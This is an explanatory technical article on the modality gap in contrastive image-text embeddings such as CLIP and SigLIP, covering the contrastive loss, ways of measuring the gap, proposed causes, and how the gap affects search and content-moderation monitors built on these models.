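# The modality gap in contrastive image-text embeddings and its effect on monitoring

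## Contrastive image-text models and the monitors built on them

A contrastive image-text model such as CLIP represents images and texts as vectors in one space, but images occupy one region and texts another, so even a photograph and its caption are separated. This separation is called the modality gap. Monitors are automatic systems that search, explain, filter or classify content so that people can oversee it. The gap is present whenever a monitor built on such a model compares an image with a text.

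Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. They found it in models of photographs, videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences. The gap seems odd at first because contrastive training is meant to make matching pairs similar.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents an image or a text. A contrastive image-text model produces embeddings with two separate networks, an image encoder that takes in pixels and a text encoder that takes in words. Both put out lists of the same length, typically several hundred numbers. Each list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow from the centre of the space. People can rarely interpret a single number in the list, and the useful information is in the angles between the arrows.

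Before comparing two embeddings, the model divides each by its own length. The vector (3, 4), for example, has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Every arrow then has length one and ends on the surface of a sphere. The score for how well two embeddings match is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The dot product u · v multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Because both vectors have been scaled to length 1, this equals their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The squared distance between the scaled vectors is 2(1 − u · v), so a caption that is far from its image has a low similarity to it.

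### The contrastive loss

OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on images from the internet and their accompanying text. OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement describes the training task as picking the text that belongs to a given image out of 32,768 candidates.

At each training step the model takes a batch of N image-text pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every text. That gives N matching pairs and N² − N mismatched ones. Write x_i for the embedding of image i, y_i for the embedding of its caption, and τ for the temperature. The image-to-text half of the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can, is

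$$L_{\text{image}\to\text{text}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image i, out of all the captions in the batch. The text-to-image half of the loss instead uses the probability of the right image for each caption, out of all the images in the batch. The full loss is the average of the two halves.

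For example, a batch might contain photographs of a dog, a car and a lighthouse, each paired with its caption. Illustrative values for the nine image-caption similarities are as follows.

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red car" | "a lighthouse at night" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Car photo | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Lighthouse photo | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The image-to-text half of the loss works along the rows. Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 turns the dog photo's row into 30, 28 and 25, and the softmax then gives the correct caption a probability of about 0.88. The text-to-image half works down the columns. The caption "a red car" has a similarity of 0.29 to its own photo and 0.28 to the dog photo, so the correct photo gets a probability of only 0.73. The other four probabilities all exceed 0.98. Nearly all of the loss, which is about 0.08, therefore comes from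 the high similarity between the dog photo and the car caption, and the next training step will mostly reduce that similarity.

The temperature controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the wrong captions most similar to the image. At 0.01, the car caption weighs about twenty times as much as the lighthouse caption in the dog photo's row. At 0.1, with the same similarities, it would weigh only 1.35 times as much, and the probability of the right caption would drop to 0.41. CLIP adjusts its temperature during training, and Liang and colleagues give the final value as 1/100.

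Only differences within a row or a column affect this loss, so adding 0.6 to all nine numbers does not change it. A matching pair therefore doesn't need a similarity near 1, only one higher than those of the mismatched pairs in its row and column. This allows a modality gap but does not explain why one appears.

The loss also counts every other caption in the batch as wrong, even one that happens to fit the image. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, call this assumption "noisy and imperfect", though their model, SigLIP, keeps it. Instead of making captions compete, SigLIP judges separately for each cell of the table whether the text belongs to the image. It multiplies the cosine similarity by a learned scale (the inverse of a temperature), adds a learned bias, and turns the result into a probability with the sigmoid function. Mismatched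 pairs vastly outnumber matching ones, so Zhai and colleagues start the bias at −10, which means the untrained model gives almost every pair a low probability of matching. Here too, a matching pair only has to score above a threshold, which the model adjusts as it trains. SigLIP's embeddings still show a modality gap, according to *BiCLIP* (2026), which proposes realigning images and texts with a learned transformation.

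### Zero-shot classification and retrieval

Zero-shot classification labels an image with the class whose text description has the most similar embedding, without any training on that task. To sort pet photographs, a user writes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the text encoder embeds both phrases once. The image encoder then embeds each photograph, and the phrase with the higher cosine similarity gives the label. If the scores are 0.27 for dog and 0.22 for cat, the label is dog, with odds of about 148 to 1 under CLIP's temperature.

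Those odds compare only the labels supplied, so a photograph of a bus would also be classified as a dog or a cat if those were the only options. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the method for oversight. OpenAI gave CLIP photographs of faces and labels that mixed racial categories with terms such as "criminal" and "animal". The model put people aged 20 or under into one of the offensive categories about 32.3% of the time. Adding the label "child" reduced the figure to about 8.7%, without any change to the model or the photographs.

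Text-to-image retrieval ranks many images by their similarity to one text. When a picture editor searches an archive for "a flooded street", the text encoder embeds the phrase and the system lists the photographs, starting with the most similar. The image embeddings do not depend on the query, so the system can compute them once and store them. Each new search then requires one run of the text encoder and a series of multiplications, so the method suits very large collections.

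### Four uses in monitoring

In both of those examples, every score compares an image with a text. Monitors vary more in what they compare, and whether the gap can affect a monitor depends on the kind of comparison it makes.

An investigator may want to search messages, screenshots and web pages with a single typed query. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this task. An item with both a picture and text is represented by a weighted sum of its two embeddings, and all items go into one ranked list. Text-to-text matches are therefore ranked against text-to-image matches. In one of the paper's examples, the query "Mountain Fuji" ranks a photograph of the mountain below the sentence "this is a great paper".

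Other monitors use image and text embeddings together to describe in words what an image contains or what a vision model gets wrong. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2024) rebuilds an image's embedding as a weighted sum of text embeddings, usually 10 to 30 from a vocabulary of 15,000 words and two-word phrases. The terms with the largest weights serve as the description. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen et al., 2023) trains a classifier on image embeddings and then feeds it the embeddings of sentences, such as a description of a bird species "on the ocean". The sentences it misclassifies show which kinds of photograph it is likely to fail on, without anyone having to collect those photographs first.

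A filter for unsafe images can store a list of forbidden concepts and flag any image whose embedding is too close to one of them. The safety checker for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, works this way. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, it compares each generated image with a hidden list of concepts in CLIP's text embedding space, and each concept has a hand-set weight. The filter therefore compares images with text, and it acts on the size of the score, whereas a search engine needs only the order of the scores.

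The last use needs no list of concepts. A developer embeds labelled examples and trains a small classifier on the embeddings. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested five established image safety classifiers. Four of them rest on CLIP, and two of those four are linear classifiers trained on image embeddings, which in effect compare images with images and use no text. A detector can also use only text. In *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), a small network screens the prompts that users send to an image generator, working from their CLIP text embeddings. The gap becomes a concern when a detector trained on one modality is applied to the other, for instance when a classifier trained on harmful sentences is given photographs.

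### Where these embeddings remain in use

Image moderation has shifted from contrastive models towards generative vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input and respond in text. Generative models are attractive because they can apply a written policy, give reasons for their decisions and cover a new category of harm when their instructions are changed, whereas a similarity filter only returns a number. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a moderator of this kind that reached 92.0% accuracy on one of the paper's own test sets, higher than OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o, and ran more than 16 times as fast.

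Generative models as a class look weaker in comparisons on other people's data. In *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran many systems on the UnsafeBench test images and scored them by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls both when a filter misses unsafe images and when it flags safe ones. The Stable Diffusion filter scored 0.320, and MultiHeaded, a linear classifier on CLIP image embeddings, scored 0.500. GPT-4o scored 0.555, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 0.358. ImageGuard, a generative model that Li, Shi and colleagues had trained for the purpose, scored 0.683. The general-purpose models in this test date from 2024 and are several generations old, so the margins are weak evidence about models in late 2026.

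These scores also do not show that the modality gap limits the older filters. MultiHeaded does not compare images with text, so the gap cannot explain its result. The Stable Diffusion filter looks for concepts such as "nude" and "porn", while UnsafeBench covers eleven categories that include hate, deception and spam. The filter was not designed to detect spam and would miss it even without a modality gap.

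Outside moderation, researchers still use contrastive embeddings. *BiCLIP* and *Disciplined Diffusion*, both from 2026, build on them for image classification and prompt screening, and *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) still covers SpLiCE. In search tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, CLIP with a simple correction for the gap outscored an embedding model built from a generative vision-language model, with 75 times less computation. Because they need less computation, contrastive models also help build the systems that replaced them. To assemble training data for SafeVision, Xu and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a web collection of some 400 million image-text pairs, for harmful images. They first ran a fine-tuned SigLIP over the collection, then used four generative models to examine only the images it flagged.

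## How the gap is measured

The simplest measure of the modality gap is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. Take N images with embeddings x_i and their captions with embeddings y_i, all scaled to length one. The gap vector g is the difference between the two averages, and the length of g is the distance between them:

$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i$$

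Liang and colleagues made the first such measurement. They ran CLIP on 5,000 image-caption pairs from MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and found a distance of 0.82.

### What a distance of 0.82 means

On a sphere of radius one, two embeddings can be at most 2 apart, and two at right angles are about 1.41 apart. The averages lie inside the sphere, because arrows that point in different directions partly cancel out. The formula that turns the distance between two single embeddings into a similarity therefore doesn't apply to 0.82. Squaring the distance gives a more useful reading:

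$$\|g\|^2=\bar{s}_{\text{image, image}}+\bar{s}_{\text{text, text}}-2\,\bar{s}_{\text{image, text}}$$

Each term on the right is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of that kind, including unrelated pairs. The square of 0.82 is 0.67, so two items of the same modality are on average about half that, or 0.34, more similar than an image and a text. This is a large difference for CLIP, since a lead of 0.05 was decisive in the earlier example of the pet photographs.

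The embeddings of an image and its own caption are farther apart than the average image embedding and the average text embedding. Zhang and colleagues measured a typical image-caption distance of 1.18 for CLIP on MSCOCO, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.30.

### Gap sizes by model and dataset

In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between means for six models on the LAION, MSCOCO and ImageNet datasets. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes, they wrote the texts themselves from about 80 templates per class. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP, and "large" marks the bigger version of a model.

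| Model | LAION | MSCOCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| CLIP, large | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| SigLIP | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| SigLIP2 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.13 |

The MSCOCO figure for CLIP reproduces the 2022 result. SigLIP and its successor SigLIP2 have a larger distance than CLIP on every dataset, although SigLIP matches MSCOCO images with their captions better than CLIP does. The distance also depends heavily on the dataset. OpenCLIP's is about 50% larger on ImageNet than on LAION. A figure for CLIP's gap is therefore incomplete without the dataset it was measured on.

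Part of this dependence comes from how varied a dataset is. Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, measured the mean resultant length, which is the length of a modality's average embedding. It is near 0 if the embeddings point in all directions and near 1 if they lie in a narrow cone. For chest X-rays and their reports, CLIP's values were 0.970 for images and 0.915 for texts. For COCO-QA, a set of everyday photographs with questions about them, they were 0.691 and 0.852. Narrower cones increase the distance between the means even if the angle between the cones is no larger. If the two average directions were at right angles in both datasets, these lengths would give a distance of 1.33 for the X-rays and 1.10 for the photographs.

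Restrepo and colleagues also tested BioMedCLIP and MedSigLIP, two models trained on medical images and text. They report that both separate the modalities less than CLIP and SigLIP do on all eight datasets, and suggest that medical training counteracts the narrow cones. Their figures support this better for MedSigLIP than for BioMedCLIP. On chest X-rays, MedSigLIP's image value is 0.735, against 0.974 for SigLIP. But BioMedCLIP's image value on COCO-QA is 0.739, which is higher than CLIP's.

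### Taking pairs and spread into account

The distance between means does not depend on which caption belongs to which image. Shuffling all the captions would make every match wrong but leave both means, and therefore the distance between them, unchanged.

The distance between means also doesn't reflect how much of the sphere a model uses. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) compares two hypothetical models with the same distance between means. One spreads its embeddings over the whole sphere, and the other keeps them in a small part of it. Relative to the usual distance between two embeddings, the gap is small in the first model and large in the second.

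Schrodi and colleagues proposed the Relative Modality Gap (RMG) to deal with both faults:

$$\text{RMG}=\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} d(x_i,y_i)}{\frac{1}{2N(N-1)}\left(\sum_{i\neq j}d(x_i,x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j}d(y_i,y_j)\right)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} d(x_i,y_i)}$$

Here d is the distance (1 − cos)/2, where cos is cosine similarity, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The numerator is the average distance between an image and its own caption, so shuffling the captions would change it. The denominator adds the average distance between two embeddings of the same modality, a proxy for how much space the model uses.

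Suppose matching pairs have an average similarity of 0.30 and two items of the same modality have an average similarity of 0.50. The distances are then 0.35 and 0.25, and the RMG is 0.35/(0.25 + 0.35), or 0.58. If the model spread each modality more widely, so that the similarity within a modality fell to 0.10, the RMG would drop to 0.44. An RMG of 0.5 means that, on average, an image is as far from its own caption as two unrelated items of the same modality are from each other. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured 0.52 for CLIP.

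Two models can have nearly equal gaps by one measure and quite different gaps by the other. Among the CLIP models that Schrodi and colleagues compared on MSCOCO, two that differed in the amount and filtering of their training data had RMGs of 0.445 and 0.446, but distances between means of 0.356 and 0.482.

The RMG reaches zero only if every caption has exactly the same embedding as its image, so it stays positive when images and texts fill the same region but individual pairs don't match exactly. A high value can therefore come from a systematic offset between the modalities, poor matching, or both.

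### Telling images from texts

Another way to measure the gap is to test how easily a simple rule can tell image embeddings from text embeddings. Schrodi and colleagues compared the average image embedding with the average text embedding in each dimension. The averages were similar in most dimensions but very different in a few. Two of those dimensions, out of several hundred, were enough to separate the image embeddings from the text embeddings perfectly.

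These dimensions don't contain the whole gap, though. When Dhimoïla and colleagues took CLIP's embeddings and removed the dimensions that Schrodi and colleagues had identified, the distance between the image and text means fell from 0.72 to 0.22, but a linear classifier could still identify the modality every time. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of an embedding's numbers with a threshold, so it can combine small differences across many dimensions.

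In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) instead looked for a single direction, which can combine all the dimensions. They pooled the image and text embeddings and found the direction along which they varied most. In 23 combinations of model and dataset, covering CLIP and SigLIP, this direction accounted for 94.4–99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text means.

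The direction of g nearly coincides with the direction of greatest variation, so whether an input is an image or a text accounts for more of the variation in these models' embeddings than any other single direction does. The fact that g captures the whole difference between the two averages is not informative, because the difference between any two averages lies along one direction.

That direction separated the two modalities perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen embedding from one modality has a higher value than a randomly chosen one from the other, so 0.5 means the direction is useless for telling them apart. The direction of second-greatest variation scored between 0.437 and 0.781, and random directions averaged 0.500. Since the CLIP and SigLIP models all have the maximum score, separability shows that a gap exists but cannot rank these models by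 the size of the gap.

### A constant vector at right angles to the content

Zhang and colleagues proposed a simple model in which every image embedding equals its caption's embedding plus the same vector g. This vector is orthogonal to every direction in which images differ from one another or texts differ from one another. The two modalities are like identical sheets of paper held level, one above the other, with each caption directly below its image. The model also requires each modality's embeddings to average zero once the gap direction is removed.

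If the offset is constant, the vector from each caption to its image should always have the same length and direction. For CLIP on MSCOCO, the length is nearly constant, at 1.18 with a standard deviation of 0.03, but the direction varies much more. The cosine between a single pair's difference vector and the average difference vector is 0.70, so the constant vector accounts for only about half of the squared distance between an image and its caption (0.70² = 0.49), and the rest varies from pair to pair.

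The fit is better for averages over a class of objects, because much of the variation between pairs cancels out. For these averages, the cosine rises to 0.94 on MSCOCO and is 0.83 on ImageNet. Moving class averages from one modality to the other is therefore better supported than moving single embeddings.

The same pattern appears outside photographs. In ConVIRT, a model of medical images and text, single pairs were 1.22 apart, with a cosine of 0.67. Pairs were 1.35 apart in VideoCLIP and 1.33 apart in CLASP, which handles amino-acid sequences, and the cosine was 0.79 in both. Multiplying each distance by its cosine gives distances between means of roughly 0.82 for ConVIRT, 1.07 for VideoCLIP and 1.05 for CLASP.

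To test for right angles, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average image embedding from each image embedding and took the cosine of the result with g. For CLIP the mean cosine was 0.00, which is weak evidence by itself because subtracting the average forces the mean close to zero whatever the shape of the space. The standard deviation of 0.06 is stronger evidence, because it means that individual embeddings also lean very little towards g or away from it.

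The evidence that the average is zero outside the gap direction is weaker. The remaining average has coordinates of about 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.02, but small values add up over many coordinates. In 512 dimensions, as in the smaller CLIP models, they would make a vector of length 0.45, almost half the embeddings' length of 1.

Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, repeated the right-angle test on several models and datasets and again found cosines near zero, but they state that g is not completely orthogonal to the embeddings in practice. Removing from g every direction in which the embeddings vary can leave a much shorter vector. This is compatible with the small cosines, because a vector can overlap slightly with each of many directions and lose most of its length once all those overlaps are removed. The two sheets of paper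 are a good approximation for single comparisons, but a correction that relies on exact right angles may be able to use only a small part of the gap.

### Whether the difference in means is the whole gap

If the gap were only an offset, centring would remove it. Centring means subtracting from each embedding the mean of its own modality, usually followed by rescaling to length one. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested this by measuring the distance between means and the Wasserstein distance before and after centring. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of moving one cloud of points onto another, where moving a point farther costs more. It therefore responds to differences in the shape of the two clouds as well as in their position. These are the results on LAION:

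| Model | Distance between means, before | After centring | Wasserstein distance, before | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.723 | 0.009 | 0.679 | 0.686 |
| SigLIP | 0.969 | 0.009 | 0.940 | 0.669 |
| SigLIP2 | 1.079 | 0.007 | 0.901 | 0.767 |

The two measures have different scales, so only the change in each is meaningful. Centring brought the means together in all three models. The Wasserstein distance stayed the same for CLIP but fell by 29% for SigLIP and 15% for SigLIP2. On this measure, the offset between the means explains a fair part of the difference between SigLIP's image and text embeddings, and none of the difference between CLIP's.

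Dhimoïla and colleagues measured embeddings reconstructed by a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds each embedding from a few learned features), not the originals. This probably matters little, because the original embeddings gave almost the same values before centring. Centring is a more serious problem. It spreads the embeddings over more of the sphere, which by itself increases the Wasserstein distance between the two clouds, so an unchanged distance could hide some real improvement.

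A second test on CLIP does not rely on that distance. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured the distance from each embedding to its tenth-nearest image embedding and used that number alone to guess whether the embedding came from an image or a text. The best threshold was right 100% of the time before centring and 99% after it. The accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 50%, which is no better than chance, while the RMG fell only from 0.52 to 0.45. After centring, texts and images share an average and no flat boundary separates them, but texts still lie farther from images than images do from one another. Removing the learned features that were active for only one modality reduced the accuracy of the neighbour test to 63%, so this method can remove much of the difference that centring leaves.

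The means also have to come from the same dataset as the embeddings. In the same experiments, subtracting LAION's means from MSCOCO embeddings left the image and text means 0.354 apart for CLIP, 0.375 for SigLIP and 0.507 for SigLIP2. A monitor that estimates g on one dataset and applies it to another would keep a large part of the offset.

*The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) also reports that centring removes only part of the gap. Centring reduced what the paper calls the centroid gap from 0.686 to 0.020 but left the "distribution gap" at 0.685. The paper defines the distribution gap as the average cosine distance between matching pairs after centring, so centring could hardly have changed it. The figure does show that a centred image and its centred caption have an average similarity of only about 0.315, though some of the distance between them may be ordinary mismatch between a photograph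 and a short caption rather than a difference between the modalities as a whole.

Research on audio supports the same conclusion. In *COMET*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied CLAP models, which are trained like CLIP but on audio and text. After centring, they looked for pairs of directions, one in each modality, along which matching audio clips and texts vary together. This shared variation was strong in the first few pairs and fell almost to zero within the first 100, in spaces that typically have 768 or 1,024 dimensions. The remaining directions mostly hold variation specific to one modality. Zhu and colleagues found meaningful structure in what is left after removing the offset, whereas an earlier account had treated this remainder as random noise.

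### What each measure can detect

Papers may reach different conclusions about whether a method has closed the gap because they use different measures. For example, centred CLIP embeddings have no gap when it is measured as the distance between the image and text means, but the two modalities are still almost completely separated under the neighbour test.

| Measure | What it detects | What it cannot detect |
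|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | An average offset between images and texts | Whether pairs match, how much of the sphere the model uses, or any difference in shape |
| Mean resultant length | How narrow a cone one modality occupies | Where the other modality lies |
| Relative Modality Gap | How far apart matching pairs are, compared with the spread within each modality | Whether the cause is a shared offset or poor matching |
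| Linear classifier or AUC | Whether a flat boundary separates the modalities | The size of the gap once separation is perfect, or differences in shape between clouds with the same mean |
| Length and direction of pair differences | How well one constant vector describes the gap | Whether the remaining variation is noise or has structure |
| Distance between matching pairs after centring | Mismatch that a constant offset does not explain | The size of the original offset |
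| Wasserstein distance | Differences in both the position and the shape of the two clouds | Whether the right pairs match, or whether a change comes from the gap or from the overall spread |
| Distance to the tenth-nearest image | Whether texts lie farther from images than images do from one another | Whether the right pairs match, or the size of the gap once accuracy is near 100% |

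## Why training leaves a gap

The contrastive loss allows a modality gap, but that does not explain why nearly every model ends up with one. Researchers have attributed the gap to a model's random initial weights, to a low temperature, to captions that leave out most of what an image shows, and to the way embeddings move during training. Experiments support each explanation, but there is also evidence that most of them are incomplete.

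### The cone effect

Image and text embeddings can occupy separate regions only if each encoder uses a small part of the space. Liang and colleagues tested whether encoders do this by embedding MSCOCO data with three trained networks and computing the cosine similarity between every pair of embeddings from the same network. The averages were 0.56, 0.47 and 0.51, and no pair had a negative similarity. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost always have a similarity close to 0, so each network's embeddings lie in a narrow cone.

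The cone exists before training. In a ResNet, a common type of image network, the average similarity was 0.99 with random weights. Random networks also produced a cone when their input was pure noise. The nonlinear step between layers seems to be the cause. Random networks without it showed little cone effect, while a network with just two layers and a sigmoid step reached 0.99.

Liang and colleagues proved two theorems about this. One covers a layer with random weights followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With high probability, such a layer increases the cosine similarity of two inputs unless they were already very similar, and the probability rises with the layer's width. Each added layer therefore tends to narrow the cone.

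The other theorem concerns the cone's direction. A network's output varies partly because the inputs differ and partly because the random weights differ. The share of variation that comes from the weights has a lower bound, which depends on the average cosine similarity in the previous layer. In a deep network that similarity is close to 1, so an embedding's position depends almost entirely on the weights. Consistent with the theorem, an experiment that gave the same data to the same network with 25 different draws of random weights produced 25 separate cones.

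The two encoders in a contrastive image-text model start with separate random weights, so their embeddings form two cones with a gap between them before any training. The same would happen if both encoders took photographs as input.

### Training from a start without a gap

Liang and colleagues tested whether training closes the starting gap by training two versions of CLIP from scratch on MSCOCO, with the temperature fixed at 0.01. One version started normally, with a distance of 1.19 between the mean image and text embeddings. In the other, they applied a fixed rotation to the text embeddings to bring them as close as possible to the image embeddings, which reduced the starting distance to 0.04.

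After training, the normal version had a gap of about 1.30 and the rotated version a gap of about 0.75. The rotated version started with almost no gap, so training can create one. The starting weights also matter, since the normal version ended with the larger gap. Its gap also grew during training, so the loss did more than preserve the initial separation.

### The role of temperature

Liang and colleagues suspected that training leaves a gap because a gap lowers the loss. They moved the trained CLIP model's image and text embeddings toward each other along the gap vector, rescaled them to length one, and recalculated the loss without retraining. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82, and closing the gap raised it. At higher temperatures, this increase gradually disappeared, and closing the gap began to lower the loss.

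The result at 0.01 is weak evidence on its own, because training at that temperature had already set the embeddings' positions. Retraining is a better test. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on MSCOCO at temperatures of 1/100, 1/50, 1/30, 1/20, 1/10 and 1. The gap shrank with each increase in temperature, and at the two highest it was much smaller or closed.

A newer experiment also removes the cone effect. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, trained two image encoders with the same design and starting weights. Each encoder received a differently distorted copy of the same handwritten digit. There was no gap before training, but training at a temperature of 0.01 produced a gap of 0.75. The gap shrank at higher temperatures, reaching 0.07 at 0.09, and stayed at about that level up to a temperature of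 1. Over the same range, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two encoders' outputs apart fell from 100% to about 50%.

Mager and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs and captions. CLIP had a gap of 0.88 after they fine-tuned it on MSCOCO with a learned temperature, which starts at 0.01 and cannot go lower. Raising the temperature to 0.70 during fine-tuning reduced the gap to 0.02, although the model then ranked the right caption first much less often.

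Their explanation starts from images that the model gets wrong. Write s_ij for the similarity between image i and caption j. If a wrong caption has the highest similarity to image i, the loss for that image at a low temperature is approximately

$$L_i\approx\frac{\max_j s_{ij}-s_{ii}}{\tau}$$

At a temperature of 0.01, a wrong caption whose similarity to the image is 0.02 higher than the correct caption's adds about 2 to the loss. If the model cannot correct the ranking, it can still halve this loss by halving all the differences between similarities. Every caption then has nearly the same similarity to the image, which means the captions form a tight cluster.

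This argument assumes that there are errors training cannot remove. It is also incomplete, because the similarities would be just as uniform if all the images and captions sat in one tight cluster with no gap between them.

A small simulation by Liang and colleagues supports the idea that errors help maintain the gap. They placed six image-text pairs on an ordinary sphere and arranged two of them so that each image was closer to the other's caption than to its own. At a low temperature, closing the gap raised the loss, as it had in CLIP, but only when these two mismatched pairs were present.

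### Captions that leave out most of the image

Some errors of this kind are unavoidable because real captions leave out much of what their images show. A photograph of a dog on a beach also shows the breed, the weather, the colour of the collar and the people in the background, but its caption may mention only the dog and the beach. Schrodi and colleagues call this difference information imbalance and consider it the main cause of the modality gap.

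An image does not determine which of its details a caption will mention, so the image encoder cannot place the image exactly where the caption will be. This limits how similar matching pairs can become. Once they reach that limit, the model can only lower the loss further by making mismatched pairs less similar. CLIP's loss only compares images with texts, so this drives the two modalities apart.

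To test the idea, Schrodi and colleagues built a synthetic dataset of handwritten digits that vary in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. A full caption names the digit and all five attributes, as in "yellow-swelling-thickening-9-large-fracture". The sparsest captions name the digit and one attribute, as in "yellow-9". Only the captions changed between levels of detail. For each level, they trained small CLIP models three times and averaged the results.

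The gap shrank as the captions became more detailed. Models trained on captions with all five attributes also began with two separate cones and a large gap, but training closed it. This is strong evidence that the cone effect does not by itself explain why a gap remains after training.

The second test used CC12M, a collection of web images with captions. Schrodi and colleagues trained one CLIP model on about 9.3 million complete captions, another on a random half of each caption, and a third on a random quarter. Again, fuller captions led to a smaller gap. But cutting a caption at random can also remove its main subject, so this test changed both how much detail the captions left out and how well they identified their images.

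Models trained on filtered web data show a weaker version of the same effect. Filtering removes many pairs whose text has little to do with the image. On a pool of up to 1.28 billion pairs, the distance between means on MSCOCO was 0.898 without filtering and between 0.742 and 0.892 with various filters. On the largest pool, ten times that size, filtering made little difference to this distance, which was 0.875 without it and 0.849 or 0.862 with it.

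Chowers and colleagues dispute that information imbalance causes the gap. They analyse a training set of two images that share one caption and show that the loss is lowest when all three embeddings coincide. But this example has no mismatched captions, so the model doesn't need to keep any embeddings apart.

Schrodi and colleagues worked through an example with two images and two captions, all placed on a circle, in which one third of the training pairs were wrong. They searched possible positions in steps of 6° and found the lowest loss when the two images were 42° apart and each caption was 84° from its own image, on the side away from the other image. When all the pairs were correct, each caption coincided with its image. Imperfect pairs can therefore make the loss lowest when there is a gap, at least in an example this small.

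### A gap between two encoders that see the same images

A gap can remain even when the pairs are perfect, so imperfect pairs can't be the only cause. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, tested this by replacing CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder and giving both encoders identical photographs. They also moved the second encoder's embeddings onto the first's before training. After 1,200 passes through 2,048 photographs, the loss had fallen to zero, but the encoders' mean embeddings were 0.06 apart and a linear classifier separated their outputs with 100% accuracy.

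Fahim and colleagues proposed the name "contrastive gap" because only one modality was involved. They attribute the gap to the large amount of unused room in a 512-dimensional space, where the loss can reach zero while the embeddings still occupy a small region. When they trained a version of CLIP with three-dimensional embeddings on 1,000 images and captions, the gap closed and the embeddings spread over the whole sphere.

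Schrodi and colleagues repeated the test with pairs of identical photographs and got almost the same result. They then cropped the second copy half the time during training, so that it sometimes showed less than the first. This cropping raised the final gap from 0.06 to 0.27. The table compares these results with the other experiments that controlled the starting gap.

| Experiment | Training pairs | Distance between means at the start | After training |
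|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, normal start | Photographs and captions | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Liang and colleagues, rotated start | Photographs and captions | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Fahim and colleagues | Identical photographs | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Schrodi and colleagues | Identical photographs | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Schrodi and colleagues | Photographs, one copy sometimes cropped | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Mager and colleagues, temperature 0.01 | Two distorted copies of a digit | About 0 | 0.75 |
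| Mager and colleagues, temperature 0.09 | Two distorted copies of a digit | About 0 | 0.07 |

Two encoders trained with a contrastive loss can thus produce a gap even when the pairs match perfectly, but in these tests that gap was less than a tenth of CLIP's 0.82. All the large gaps came from pairs that did not match exactly. The digit experiment also suggests that "imbalance" is too narrow a term, because a large gap appeared at the low temperature even though neither copy of the digit carried more information than the other. Both copies had gone through the same kinds of distortion.

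### Why the gap closes so slowly

Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, studied how the gap changes over the course of training. They assumed that images and texts lie on two parallel sheets, so that every image has the same coordinate γ in one direction and every text has −γ. The distance between the means is then at least 2γ. If u and v are the other coordinates of an image and a text, scaled to length one, the cosine similarity of the two embeddings is

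$$(1-\gamma^2)\,u\cdot v-\gamma^2$$

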